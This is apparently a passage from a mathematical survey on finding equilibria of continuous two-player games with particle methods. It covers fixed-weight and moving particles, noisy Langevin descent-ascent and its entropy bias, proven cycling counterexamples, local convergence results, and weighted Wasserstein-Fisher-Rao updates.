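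Placing the fixed points at random doesn't avoid the problem. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested 50 and 100 particles per player on games played on spheres. In low dimensions, changing only the weights worked about as well as also moving the particles, but it became much worse as the dimension rose to 32.

Changing only the weights converges slowly, even if the starting distribution covers the whole set. A point at a small distance $r$ from an equilibrium strategy does worse by only about $r^2$, so its weight shrinks only gradually. After $k$ steps the probability is still spread over a width of about $1/\sqrt k$, which leaves an error of about $1/k$. Wang and Chizat give the same rate for the worst case, but their method, which also moves the particles, converges exponentially once it is close to an equilibrium.

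### Moving positions and equal weights

With $\alpha=0$, the particles can move anywhere but keep equal weights, so they can only represent probabilities that are multiples of $1/n$. In the circle game, each player needs an even split between two points. With 15 particles each, the closest split is 8 and 7, which leaves an error of $\tfrac{4}{15}\approx0.27$. This rounding error shrinks as $1/n$.

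A more serious problem is that nothing corrects a wrong split. In the circle game, the slopes are zero at every pair of equilibrium strategies, so no particle moves, however the x-particles are divided between their two points and the y-particles between theirs. With 100 particles on each side, there are $101\times101=10{,}201$ such arrangements, and only one of them is the equilibrium.

If the x-player has a fraction $\tfrac12+s$ of the particles on one point and the y-player has $\tfrac12+t$, the error is $4|s|+4|t|$. If each particle independently had an even chance of ending at either point, the average error with $n$ particles per player would fall as $1/\sqrt n$, and would be about 0.3 for $n=100$.

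That decline depends on the symmetry of the circle game. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues give an example in which extra particles don't help at all. The payoff is $f(x,y)=w(x)-w(y)$ with

$$w(z)=5z^4-10z^2-2z.$$

(The paper prints the middle term with a plus sign, which gives only one valley, but the argument needs two.) The players don't interact, and each does best at the lowest point of $w$, $z\approx1.05$, where $w\approx-7.05$. A barrier at $z\approx-0.10$ separates this valley from a shallower one at $z\approx-0.95$, where $w\approx-3.05$.

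A particle that starts to the left of the barrier slides into the shallow valley and stays there. If all the particles of both players start on the left, both clouds collapse to the point $-0.95$, and the error is 8. If they start evenly spread over $[-1.5,1.5]$, about 47% of them start on the left, and the error is about 3.7. A million particles would give the same error, because the split depends on the position of the barrier, not on the equilibrium.

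Particles that meet also never separate, because they follow the same gradient from then on. Wang and Chizat know of no guarantee that moving equally weighted particles without noise reaches the exact equilibrium, even when the starting distribution covers the whole strategy set. The next section covers random noise, which can push particles over the barrier.

### Changing both

If the weights can change too, probability can reach the deep valley without any particle crossing the barrier. A particle in the shallow valley does worse by 4.0, so the ratio of its weight to that of a particle in the deep valley shrinks as $e^{-4\alpha t}$. By $\alpha t=3$, the ratio has fallen by a factor of about 160,000. This works only if at least one particle started to the right of the barrier. If ten particles are drawn at random from $[-1.5,1.5]$, the chance that none starts there is about 1 in 2,000.

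Changing both positions and weights removes the grid's limit on positions and the $1/n$ limit on weights, but it adds one number per particle and requires choosing two speeds. The particle game is also still nonconvex. A particle can lose nearly all its weight early on and recover slowly if a later change in the opponent's particles makes it useful. When *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) trained small mixtures of networks with adjustable weights, some networks' weights in the mixture shrank during training, so it added a penalty on weights far from equal.

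### The mean-field limit

Each particle's motion depends on the opponent's cloud only through an average. If the opponent's particles are many and nearly independent, that average is close to its expected value, by the law of large numbers. As $n$ grows, the randomness in the starting points and in any added noise averages out, and the two clouds approach a pair of distributions that evolve deterministically. This evolution is called the mean-field limit, and it is much easier to analyse than thousands of interacting particles.

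Domingo-Enrich and colleagues proved this for two methods, one that moves equally weighted particles with noise and one that changes both positions and weights without noise. They define the distance between two distributions as the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must travel to turn one into the other. For any fixed time $T$, the expected squared distance between the $n$-particle clouds and the mean-field distributions tends to zero as $n\to\infty$, uniformly over the times from 0 to $T$. The Nikaido-Isoda error also converges, though for the method that changes weights, this is the error of the time-averaged clouds.

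The proof for the noisy method pairs every real particle with an ideal one.

1. The ideal particle has the same starting point and the same noise, but responds to the mean-field distribution instead of the $n$ actual opponents.
2. The ideal particles are independent, so the law of large numbers applies to them directly.
3. The gap between real and ideal particles has two sources: their different positions and the difference between the real and ideal opponents. Both feed back into the gap, so it can grow exponentially, but the starting amount tends to zero as $n\to\infty$.

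Because of the third step, the proof multiplies the law-of-large-numbers error by a factor with about 24 billion digits, even if $T$ and the constant that bounds how fast the gradients change are both 1. This doesn't affect the theorem, which only concerns the limit, but it means that the proof gives no usable value of $n$.

Nilsson and Nyquist (2022), in *A Note on Large Deviations for Interacting Particle Dynamics*, prove a large deviation principle for the noisy method, which describes the exponentially small probability that a large cloud strays from its limit. Lazić, Liu and Majka (2026), in *On propagation of chaos for the Fisher-Rao gradient flow*, treat particles with fixed positions and changing weights in minimisation problems with an entropy term. That term depends on the logarithm of a density, and a finite cloud has no density, so they first smooth the cloud. Their limit also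 holds over a fixed time, and they give no convergence rate.

### Why the fixed time matters

The theorem describes what happens at a fixed time as the number of particles grows. To compute an equilibrium, one instead fixes the number of particles and runs the algorithm for a long time, which can give a different answer.

Suppose the game is $(x-y)^2$ on $[0,1]$, with equal weights and no noise. All the y-particles start at $\tfrac12$, and the x-particles start at random points in the interval. The y-particles and the mean of the x-particles, $\bar x$, both move with velocity $2(y-\bar x)$, so the gap between them stays constant until the y-particles reach 0 or 1.

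In the mean-field limit this gap is zero. The y-particles never move, the x-particles gather at $\tfrac12$, and the error tends to $\tfrac14$. With $n$ particles the gap is typically about $0.29/\sqrt n$, so the y-particles drift steadily towards one end of the interval, the x-particles follow, and both finish there with an error of 1. This takes about 9 units of time with 100 particles and about 87 with 10,000. Up to any fixed time, a large enough cloud stays as close to the limit as we like, but each finite cloud almost surely ends up in a different state from the limit.

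*Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent-ascent and associated particle system* (Seo, Shin and colleagues, 2026) states that the standard bounds on the particle error for the noisy method have the form $e^{Lt}n^{-\eta}$, where $n$ is the number of particles, $t$ is time, and $L$ and $\eta$ are positive constants. The bounds are therefore informative only up to times of order $\ln n$. With $L=1$ and $\eta=\tfrac12$, keeping the bound below 0.1 takes about 2.2 million particles up to time 5 and about 49 billion up to time 10.

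These are upper bounds, and actual particle clouds may do far better. Seo and colleagues show that noisy particles that start near the equilibrium stay near it for a time exponential in $n$. In *Symmetric Mean-field Langevin Dynamics for Distributional Minimax Problems*, Kim, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023) instead make the particles follow an average of past gradients, and obtain a bound that doesn't grow with time.

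### Choosing the number of particles

The cloud needs at least as many particles as the equilibrium has support points, which is a number usually not known in advance. For a separable payoff, the bound by Stein and colleagues gives a starting number, such as three per player in the circle game. Without such a bound, starting with too many particles is better, because surplus particles can merge or lose their weight. In an experiment with a random payoff, Wang and Chizat gave each player 15 particles, and these settled on three points.

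Extra particles also make it more likely that every useful valley has one. Suppose the equilibrium uses three strategies, and each random starting point has a 0.1 probability of being within reach of any given one. The chance that $n$ particles miss at least one strategy is at most $3\times0.9^n$, which drops below 1% at $n=55$. In high dimensions, the regions from which particles can reach these strategies may be a tiny fraction of the set, in which case random starts need far more particles or some noise.

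When the support is large or infinite, we can use sampling to show how few particles can be enough. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and we draw $n$ x-particles independently from an equilibrium strategy and give them equal weights.

1. Against any one reply by the y-player, the cloud's average payoff exceeds the expected one by more than 0.1 with probability at most $e^{-0.02n}$, by Hoeffding's inequality.
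2. Over a grid of $10^{10}$ replies, the chance that this happens anywhere is at most $10^{10}e^{-0.02n}$.
3. This is below 1 once $n$ reaches 1,152, so some cloud of 1,152 equally weighted particles stays within 0.1 of the value or below it against every reply on the grid.

The number of particles needed depends on the size of the grid only through its logarithm. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* uses this argument for adversarial networks whose fake-detecting network has $p$ parameters. If the generators can produce any single output almost exactly, an approximate equilibrium needs only $p\log(p/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ equally weighted generators, up to constants. For large networks this is far too many to use in practice, and in the paper's experiments memory limited the mixtures to about five networks a side. The argument also draws its particles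 from an unknown equilibrium, so it proves that a small cloud exists without finding one. *PAPAL* (Ding, Dong and Fang, 2023) does give explicit bounds on running time and number of samples for a method that moves particles at random.

In practice, the simplest check is to double $n$ and compare the errors. In the sphere games of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, 50 and 100 particles gave similar errors, which they took as confirmation that the clouds were already close to the mean-field limit. But similar errors don't show that the limit is an equilibrium. In the double-well game, 50 and 100 evenly spread particles would both give an error of about 3.7, so we also need to check that the error is small.

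## Moving particles with noise

Particles of equal weight that only follow their gradients can settle in the wrong valley, as nearly half of them did in the double-well game of the previous section. The usual remedy in minimisation is to also move every particle a little at random at each step, so that it sometimes climbs out. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues do this for both players' particles in their method, Langevin descent-ascent. It is named after the physicist Paul Langevin, who described how a particle moves when molecules jostle it.

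Each player has $n$ particles of equal weight. A step with step size $\eta$ and temperature $\tau$ goes as follows.

1. For each x-particle, average the slope $\partial_xf(x_i,y_j)$ over all the y-particles. For each y-particle, average $\partial_yf(x_i,y_j)$ over all the x-particles.
2. Move each x-particle downhill by $\eta$ times its average slope, and each y-particle uphill by $\eta$ times its own.
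3. Add an independent normal random number with standard deviation $\sqrt{2\eta\tau}$ to every coordinate of every particle.

For an x-particle this amounts to

$$x_i\;\leftarrow\;x_i-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{j}\partial_xf(x_i,y_j)+\sqrt{2\eta\tau}\,\xi_i,$$

where $\xi_i$ is a standard normal draw. The noise scales with $\sqrt\eta$ because random moves partly cancel. Over $1/\eta$ steps, which make up one unit of time, they add up to a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\tau}$ whatever the step size. In the circle game with $\eta=0.001$ and $\tau=0.1$, the noise in one step is about 0.014 of the circumference, and the gradient moves a particle by at most 0.025.

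Particles escape from a valley sooner at a higher temperature $\tau$. In the double-well game, the barrier is 3.15 above the floor of the shallow valley, so the average escape time grows like $e^{3.15/\tau}$ as $\tau$ falls. Kramers' formula, a standard approximation for such escapes, gives about 6 units of time at $\tau=1$, 135 at $\tau=0.5$ and $10^{13}$ at $\tau=0.1$. However, the noise at a high temperature also keeps particles away from the bottom of the right valley.

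### The game with entropy added

Randomly moving particles drift, on average, from crowded places to emptier ones. For a large cloud with density $\mu$, the noise has the same effect as an extra velocity $-\tau\nabla\log\mu$. Adding the gradient step, the x-cloud moves with velocity $-\nabla(g+\tau\log\mu)$, where $g(x)=\int f(x,y)\,d\nu(y)$ is the averaged payoff. The two clouds therefore perform gradient descent-ascent on a modified payoff,

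$$F_\tau(\mu,\nu)=\iint f\,d\mu\,d\nu+\tau\int\mu\log\mu\,dx-\tau\int\nu\log\nu\,dy.$$

The integral $\int\mu\log\mu$ is the negative of the entropy. It is smallest for the uniform distribution and grows as the distribution narrows, so the objective now penalises both players for concentrating their distributions. This is entropic regularisation, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The x-cloud stops changing when its velocity is zero everywhere, which means that $g+\tau\log\mu$ is constant. Solving for $\mu$, and doing the same for the y-player with $h(y)=\int f(x,y)\,d\mu(x)$, gives

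$$\mu(x)=\frac{e^{-g(x)/\tau}}{Z_x},\qquad \nu(y)=\frac{e^{h(y)/\tau}}{Z_y},$$

where $Z_x$ and $Z_y$ make the densities integrate to 1. These are Gibbs distributions. Each player uses every strategy, but a strategy that does worse by $\tau$ has a density lower by a factor of $e$. Since $g$ depends on $\nu$ and $h$ depends on $\mu$, the two equations have to hold together.

On compact strategy sets they have exactly one solution. It exists by the fixed-point argument behind Glicksberg's theorem, because each player's best response in the modified game is a single Gibbs distribution that varies continuously with the opponent's strategy. For uniqueness, suppose that $(\mu_1,\nu_1)$ and $(\mu_2,\nu_2)$ both solve the equations. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

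$$\tau\int(\log\mu_1-\log\mu_2)\,d(\mu_1-\mu_2)=-\iint f\,d(\mu_1-\mu_2)\,d(\nu_1-\nu_2).$$

The y-player's equation has the same right-hand side with a plus sign, so the two left-hand sides add up to zero. Neither can be negative, because the logarithm is increasing, and each is zero only if the two distributions coincide. The modified game therefore has a single equilibrium at any positive temperature, though the original may have many. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that if the mean-field limit of the noisy dynamics converges at all, it converges to this equilibrium.

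### What the noise costs in accuracy

In the circle game, we can guess the solution from symmetry. Suppose that each player's density is unchanged by a half turn. The coupling term $2\cos(2\pi(x+y))$ then averages to zero for both players, leaving only their own sine terms, so

$$\mu(x)\propto e^{-\sin(4\pi x)/\tau},\qquad\nu(y)\propto e^{\sin(4\pi y)/\tau}.$$

Both densities are indeed unchanged by a half turn, so they solve the equations, and by uniqueness nothing else does. The average of $\sin(4\pi y)$ under $\nu$ is $r=I_1(1/\tau)/I_0(1/\tau)$, where $I_0$ and $I_1$ are modified Bessel functions, and the average of $\sin(4\pi x)$ under $\mu$ is $-r$. The averaged payoffs are therefore $g(x)=\sin(4\pi x)+r$ and $h(y)=\sin(4\pi y)-r$, and the Nikaido-Isoda error in the original game is

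$$(1-r)-(-1+r)=2\left(1-\frac{I_1(1/\tau)}{I_0(1/\tau)}\right).$$

The particles gather around the two correct strategies in equal numbers, and all of the error comes from their spread around them. At low temperatures the error is close to $\tau$. The table also shows how long the x-cloud takes to halve an imbalance between its two valleys while the y-player stays at the fixed point.

| Temperature | Error at the fixed point | Time to halve a wrong split |
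|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | about 3.4 million |

Lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 makes the answer six times as accurate but slows the correction by a factor of about eight million. With $\eta=0.001$, the last entry corresponds to 3.4 billion steps. Finite clouds add further error because the noise keeps moving particles between the valleys. With 100 particles a side, the random split alone contributes an average error of about 0.3 at any one moment, as calculated for independent particles in the previous section.

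For a general payoff, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ at the fixed point if

$$\frac1\tau\;\ge\;\frac4\varepsilon\,\log\!\left(2\,\frac{1-V}{V}\Big(\frac{2K}{\varepsilon}-1\Big)\right).$$

Here $K$ is the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs, $L$ is the steepest slope of the payoff, and $V$ is the smallest share of a strategy set that a ball of radius $\varepsilon/(2L)$ can occupy. The ball appears because a smooth payoff has a small region of nearly best replies around a best reply. The Gibbs distribution must put enough probability on that region to outweigh all the poor strategies elsewhere, so a smaller region requires a lower temperature.

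The bound is conservative. In the circle game, $K=4\sqrt2$ and $L$ is at most $8\pi$, so for $\varepsilon=0.1$ the bound requires a temperature of about 0.0023, while the exact formula shows that 0.19 is already low enough. The bound does give the right dependence on dimension. The volume $V$ shrinks exponentially with the number of coordinates $d$, so the magnitude of its logarithm grows in proportion to $d$, and the temperature has to fall like $1/d$. A direct estimate gives the same scaling. Around a smooth, isolated best reply, the noise in each coordinate reduces a player's payoff by about $\tau/2$, which makes the total error about $d\tau$. To keep it at 0.1 in 32 dimensions, $\tau$ would have to be about 0.003.

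Noise also rules out sparse solutions, because the Gibbs densities are positive everywhere, even when the true equilibrium uses only two points. Anyone who needs a short list of strategies has to look for clusters among the particles afterwards.

### Does the cloud get there?

With one player, the distribution of particles converges at every temperature. The modified payoff falls as the particles move, and the log-Sobolev inequality, a property of Gibbs distributions, makes it fall exponentially, though perhaps very slowly. With two players, one pushes the modified payoff down and the other pushes it up, so it no longer measures progress.

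Wang and Chizat (2024), in *Open problem*, asked whether the mean-field dynamics still converges to the Gibbs pair for every smooth payoff on a torus (a box whose opposite sides are joined, like the circle in one dimension) and every temperature. They listed several senses in which it might. For distributions $(\mu,\nu)$ and the Gibbs pair $(\mu^*,\nu^*)$,

$$\frac{\rho}{2}\Big(W_2^2(\mu,\mu^*)+W_2^2(\nu,\nu^*)\Big)\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\mu^*)+\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\nu^*)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{NI}_\tau(\mu,\nu)}{\tau}.$$

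$W_2$ is the distance between distributions from the previous section, based on how far probability has to move. KL is the relative entropy, which compares densities. $\mathrm{NI}_\tau$ is the Nikaido-Isoda error computed with $F_\tau$, and $\rho$ is a positive constant. If the error tends to zero, then KL and $W_2$ do too, which makes convergence of the error the strongest of the three requirements.

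The answer was already known to be yes at temperatures of at least the order of the payoff's steepest slope, but temperatures that high are little use for finding equilibria. In the circle game, the steepest slope is at most $8\pi\approx25$. At that temperature, the fixed point has an error of 1.96, compared with 2 for the uniform distribution, which requires no computation.

At lower temperatures, there were arguments for and against convergence. When the opponent is held fixed, each player's cloud converges exponentially fast, which suggested that entropy might stop the cycling of plain gradient descent-ascent. But the flow for Mourrat's payoff on a square cycles even though each player's own problem is easy, so this reasoning can fail.

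### A double well that keeps cycling

The answer came in April 2026, and it is no. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien (2026), in *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow*, use the payoff

$$f(x,y)=\alpha xy+u(x)-u(y),\qquad u(z)=\tfrac{1}{12}z^4-\tfrac12z^2,$$

where both players choose any real number and $\alpha\ge1$ sets the strength of the coupling. Ignoring the coupling, the x-player has two equally good valleys at $\pm\sqrt3$, and the y-player has two equally good peaks at $\pm\sqrt3$. The y-player wants the two numbers to have the same sign and the x-player wants them to differ, as in matching pennies.

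If each player mixes $\sqrt3$ and $-\sqrt3$ equally, both means are zero, the coupling averages to zero, and neither player can do better by switching strategy. This mixed equilibrium has value 0. If the x-player's cloud has mean $m$ and the y-player's has mean $n$, the error is at least $\sqrt3\,\alpha(|m|+|n|)$, because the y-player can reply with whichever of $\pm\sqrt3$ has the same sign as $m$, and the x-player with whichever has the opposite sign to $n$.

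With a single particle per player and no noise, the flow is

$$\dot x=-\alpha y+x-\frac{x^3}{3},\qquad \dot y=\alpha x+y-\frac{y^3}{3}.$$

The coupling only rotates the pair. The squared distance from the origin, $r^2=x^2+y^2$, changes at the rate $2r^2-\tfrac23(x^4+y^4)$, which is positive when $r^2<3$ and negative when $r^2>6$. Every path that does not start at the origin approaches a single loop in the ring $3\le r^2\le 6$. For large $\alpha$, the loop is close to a circle of radius 2, and the pair goes around it in time about $2\pi/\alpha$.

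Now replace each particle with a narrow cloud and add noise. The coupling is linear in each player's strategy, so it pushes all the x-particles equally, by $-\alpha n$, and can't pull the cloud apart. Whether the cloud spreads depends on its variance $V$ around the mean $m$, which for a narrow cloud changes according to

$$\tfrac12\dot V\approx(1-m^2)\,V+\tau.$$

The cloud spreads while $m$ is between −1 and 1, where the payoff has its hump, and contracts while $m$ is further out. By symmetry, $m^2$ and $n^2$ have the same average over a lap. Their sum is always at least 3 on the loop, so each averages at least $\tfrac32$. Each lap therefore contracts the cloud overall, and a little noise doesn't prevent this.

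The proof turns this into an induction over laps. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien assume that at the start of a lap each variance is at most $\alpha^{-k}$ and the pair of means is within $\alpha^{1-k}$ of the loop, for some $k>\tfrac32$. A strong coupling makes the lap so short that the cloud cannot spread far before it contracts again. They show that the same bounds hold at the end of the lap. By induction, if $\alpha$ is large enough and the temperature low enough, two clouds that start concentrated near the loop follow it forever. Their means stay away from zero, so the distributions never converge.

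Along the loop, a single pair has an error of at least $3\alpha$, no matter how long it runs. Averaging over time gives a much smaller error here. For large $\alpha$ and very little noise, the distribution of all positions visited during a lap has mean zero and an error of about 0.5.

The theorem requires a sufficiently strong coupling, with no explicit threshold, but the effect also appears at a modest one. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien simulated 500 particles a side with $\alpha=1.5$, starting from clouds centred at −0.2 and 0.4. (In their description of the simulation, the coupling term in the y-particles' equation has a minus sign. It should be a plus, as in the flow above, because otherwise nothing rotates.) At a temperature of 0.25, the means and variances settled into regular oscillations, and the animations show the cloud circling near the noise-free loop. At 0.5, the means and variances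 became constant, and the particles spread over all four combinations of the two players' valleys and peaks.

The fixed point of this game is easy to compute, because its means are zero and each player's density is proportional to $e^{(x^2/2-x^4/12)/\tau}$. Its error is about 0.50 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 0.29 at 0.25, but at the lower temperature the particles do not reach the fixed point from these starting positions.

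The failure also occurs on bounded strategy sets. Seo and colleagues explain that the same argument works on a torus, the setting Wang and Chizat had asked about, after a smooth change to the payoff far from the loop.

### Starting close to the equilibrium

The dynamics does converge if it starts close enough. Seo and colleagues prove that for every twice continuously differentiable payoff on a torus there are positive constants $\delta$, $\lambda$ and $C$ such that, whenever the two starting distributions are within a total $W_2$ distance $\delta$ of the Gibbs pair,

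$$W_2(\mu_t,\mu^*)+W_2(\nu_t,\nu^*)\;\le\;Ce^{-\lambda t}\Big(W_2(\mu_0,\mu^*)+W_2(\nu_0,\nu^*)\Big).$$

The reasoning follows the proof that gradient descent-ascent converges when the payoff is strongly convex in $x$ and strongly concave in $y$, but replaces points with distributions.

1. At the Gibbs pair, $\mu^*$ minimises $F_\tau(\cdot,\nu^*)$, so sliding probability a short way in any direction can't lower the modified payoff. Its curvature along such slides is therefore at least zero.
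2. Entropy makes the curvature strictly positive. If it were zero for some slide, that slide would leave the density unchanged to first order, and a short calculation shows that only the slide that moves nothing does so.
3. The curvature changes continuously with the distributions, so it stays positive in a neighbourhood. There, $F_\tau$ behaves like a strongly convex-concave payoff, and the squared distance to the Gibbs pair shrinks at a steady rate.
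4. The neighbourhood in step 3 consists of smooth densities. A cloud of points is not a density, but the noise smooths the mean-field distribution immediately, and it can't move far in the first unit of time. A start that is close in $W_2$ is therefore also close in the stronger sense soon afterwards.

*Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics* (Wang and Chizat, 2026) independently proves a related result and gives the rate. It measures distance by $\chi^2(\mu\,\|\,\mu^*)=\int(\mu/\mu^*-1)^2\,d\mu^*$, which compares densities point by point. Near the Gibbs pair, the sum of the two players' $\chi^2$ distances shrinks exponentially at a rate of at least $2\tau\min(c_x,c_y)$. Here $c_x$ and $c_y$ are the Poincaré constants of $\mu^*$ and $\nu^*$. The Poincaré constant of a distribution is the largest $c$ for which the variance of every smooth function under that distribution is at most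 $1/c$ times its average squared slope.

The constant is small when a distribution has separate clusters, because a function can take different values on two clusters while changing only in the gap between them, where there is almost no probability. In the circle game, the rate $2\tau c$ falls from about 3 at a temperature of 0.5 to $4\times10^{-7}$ at 0.1. At the lower temperature, the wrong split between clusters is again corrected slowly, so even a cloud very close to equilibrium may take millions of units of time to get much closer.

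Wang and Chizat track a weighted sum of two errors: $\chi^2$ and a weaker norm that measures how much transport would be needed to correct the density. In the weaker norm, the effects of each player's error on the other cancel to leading order, because what one player gains from the coupling the other loses. They don't cancel in $\chi^2$ alone. Wang and Chizat's neighbourhood is more explicit than that of Seo and colleagues, and their method extends to unbounded strategy sets, but a finite cloud of particles is at infinite $\chi^2$ distance from any smooth density. The $W_2$ distance doesn't have this problem, which is why Seo and colleagues could go on to treat actual particles.

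Their particle theorem covers $N$ particles per player. If the starting clouds are within $\delta$ of the Gibbs pair with high enough probability, then for all times up to $e^{\theta N}$ the expected distance is at most

$$Ce^{-\lambda t}\times(\text{the expected initial distance})+C'N^{-\eta},$$

where the positive constants $\theta$, $\lambda$, $\eta$, $C$ and $C'$ do not depend on $N$ (this $\eta$ is an exponent, not the step size). The clouds approach the equilibrium at a rate that doesn't worsen with more particles, until they reach a floor set by the number of particles. To prove it, Seo and colleagues cut time into blocks long enough for the mean-field dynamics to halve the distance. At the start of each block, they restart the mean-field dynamics from the current positions of the particles, so the errors don't compound as they do in the usual bounds.

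The argument can only cover a limited time, because the noise will eventually take any finite cloud out of any neighbourhood of the equilibrium. In a game with an attracting loop, the particles might then circle for a long time, and nobody knows what share of the time they would spend near the loop and what share near the equilibrium. None of the theorems gives a practical way to tell whether a starting cloud is close enough to the equilibrium, so the computed error is still needed to judge the result.

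### Slowing one player down

The proofs that do cover every starting point change the dynamics. One change is to let the two players move at very different speeds. In the extreme case, the y-player's cloud jumps to its Gibbs response whenever the x-player's cloud moves at all. The x-player then faces an ordinary minimisation problem with objective

$$\Phi(\mu)=\tau\log\int e^{h(y)/\tau}\,dy+\tau\int\mu\log\mu\,dx,$$

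where $h$ depends linearly on $\mu$. This function is convex in $\mu$ and falls along the x-player's path, so the cycling disappears. Chao Ma and Lexing Ying proved convergence for this case in 2021.

Yulong Lu showed in 2023 that a finite ratio of speeds is enough for convergence. As Wang and Chizat recount in their statement of the open problem, the dynamics converges in the Nikaido-Isoda error if one player's speed is multiplied by any fixed number below a threshold that depends on the payoff and the temperature. An and Lu's *Convergence of two-timescale gradient descent ascent dynamics* (2025) also gives global guarantees when the players move at different speeds.

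The drawback is that the slow player has to wait for the fast one. In the double-well game, a y-particle must cross a barrier of 0.75 to change peaks when the coupling is weak. By Kramers' formula, this takes about 90 units of time at a temperature of 0.25 and about 8,000 at 0.1. The x-player has to move more slowly than this for the y-cloud to keep up with its Gibbs response. At $\alpha=1.5$, a lap of the noise-free loop takes between 3.1 and 6.3 units, so the slowdown is considerable. The noise is also necessary. Without it, a single y-particle stays at one peak until the x-player has moved far enough to push it off, then jumps to the other, so the pair still moves in a loop, with pauses.

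The threshold is hard to use in practice because it comes from constants in a proof, and nobody would know its value for a new payoff. A sensible procedure is to try a ratio, compute the error, and slow one player further if the means still oscillate.

### Responding to past opponents

Another remedy treats both players alike. Each particle follows a weighted average of the gradients against all the opponent's clouds so far, instead of the gradient against only the current cloud. Kim and colleagues proved that this converges in the Nikaido-Isoda error when the weight on time $t$ is $t^r$ for a fixed $r>-1$, where $r=0$ gives the plain average. Lu and Monmarché's *Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics* (2025) studies such dynamics for games with several players.

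The double-well game shows why averaging helps. The y-cloud affects the x-player only through its mean $n$. While the clouds circle, $n$ is positive for half of each cycle and negative for the other half, so its average over time tends towards zero. With averaging, the push on the x-particles therefore fades, and each particle moves as if it were alone in a double well. A cloud of such particles converges to the Gibbs distribution, which is the fixed point of the game.

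In that game, the x-player needs to store only one number, the running average of $n$. For any separable payoff with few terms, a few running averages are enough. For a general payoff, computing the gradient at a new position against an old cloud requires the old cloud's particles, so the method must either use memory that grows with the length of the run or keep a sample of past particles. The averaged gradient also responds slowly to changes in the opponent's cloud, because the average still includes old clouds.

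Kim and colleagues have a second method, which *Convergence of MFL-SDA for Distributional Minimax Optimization* (2025) describes as a symmetric double loop. An inner loop of noisy steps approximates each player's best response while the opponent's strategy stays fixed, and an outer loop moves both players part of the way towards these responses. The strategies themselves converge exponentially in the number of outer steps, whereas the averaged-gradient method guarantees convergence only for the average of the iterates. Each outer step requires a complete sampling run for both players.

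### Lowering the temperature

None of these changes removes the bias, because their limit is still the Gibbs pair at the chosen temperature. Annealing lowers the temperature during the run, and Lu's 2023 paper and Lu and Monmarché's paper both give schedules for this with their modified dynamics.

The cooling has to be slow enough for particles to keep moving between valleys. In the circle game, a wrong split takes about $0.007\,e^{2/\tau}$ units of time to get halfway to the right one. If we cool only as fast as this allows, the temperature is about 0.11 after a million units of time and 0.06 after a trillion. The error is roughly equal to the temperature, so squaring the running time doesn't quite halve the error. This estimate assumes that the starting split was wrong. If a high temperature has already produced the right split, faster cooling may do little harm, as long as the lower temperatures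 don't require a different one.

The local theorems suggest another use for cooling. In the double-well game with $\alpha=1.5$, the cloud settled at a temperature of 0.5 and cycled at 0.25. One could let it settle at 0.5 and then cool it slowly, so that it stays close to the equilibrium as the equilibrium moves, instead of starting near the loop. Whether this works depends on the size of the neighbourhood in which the equilibrium attracts the cloud, which the theorems don't give for a particular game.

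### PAPAL

Most of the results so far concern infinitely many particles in continuous time. Ding and colleagues analyse an algorithm that a computer can actually run, PAPAL, and bound the number of steps and particles it needs. Strategies can be any vectors, the payoff must lie between −1 and 1 and have bounded, smoothly varying slopes, and each player pays a penalty

$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb E|x|^2+\lambda_2\int p\log p\,dx,$$

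where $p$ is the density of the player's strategy. The first term keeps the strategies from running off to infinity, and $\lambda_2$ plays the part of the temperature.

Like extragradient, PAPAL has each player respond to a guess at the opponent's next strategy. Each round has three stages.

1. Extrapolate one player's strategy by adding a multiple of its last change.
2. Let the other player respond to this extrapolated strategy, with an additional penalty for moving far, in relative entropy, from its previous strategy.
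3. Let the first player respond to the new strategy in the same way.

In a game with a payoff table, each response would have a simple formula. Here the formula gives a density up to a constant, and the algorithm still has to draw particles from it. The logarithm of the density is a weighted sum of the payoffs against earlier opponents, with geometrically decreasing weights, plus the quadratic penalty. PAPAL samples from this density with an inner loop of noisy gradient steps. The density doesn't change during the loop, so this is the one-player problem, where noisy gradient steps do converge.

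If the sampling were perfect, the error in the regularised game would shrink exponentially with the number of rounds. Ding and colleagues bound the extra error from using finitely many particles and stopping the inner loop early, and show that the algorithm still reaches any desired accuracy from any start. The algorithm avoids the cycling of Langevin descent-ascent and does not rely on a ratio of speeds whose required value is unknown.

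The inner loop still has to cross barriers. The weights in the sum add up to at most $1/\lambda_2$, and the payoffs lie between −1 and 1, so the density can differ from a plain Gaussian by a factor between $e^{-1/\lambda_2}$ and $e^{1/\lambda_2}$. This raises the standard bound on the sampling time by a factor of up to $e^{2/\lambda_2}$, which is about 480 million at $\lambda_2=0.1$. Many payoffs will be far easier than this worst case, but keeping the bias small can take as much computation here as it does with the plain method.

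## Moving particles and changing their weights

Noise carries particles over barriers, but it also keeps them from settling exactly on the equilibrium strategies. Particles that change weight as well as position can do without it, because probability can leave a bad valley without any particle crossing the barrier. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues put both changes into one method, Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao descent-ascent. The x-player has particles $x_i$ with weights $a_i$, and the y-player has particles $y_j$ with weights $b_j$. With $g(x)=\sum_j b_jf(x,y_j)$, one step for the x-player is

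$$x_i\;\leftarrow\;x_i-\sigma\,\nabla g(x_i),\qquad a_i\;\leftarrow\;\frac{a_i\,e^{-\eta\,g(x_i)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the new weights add up to 1. The y-player does the same with $h(y)=\sum_i a_if(x_i,y)$ and both signs reversed. The step sizes are $\sigma$ for positions and $\eta$ for weights. If one x-particle does worse than another by 4, the ratio of their weights falls by 15% a step at $\eta=0.04$.

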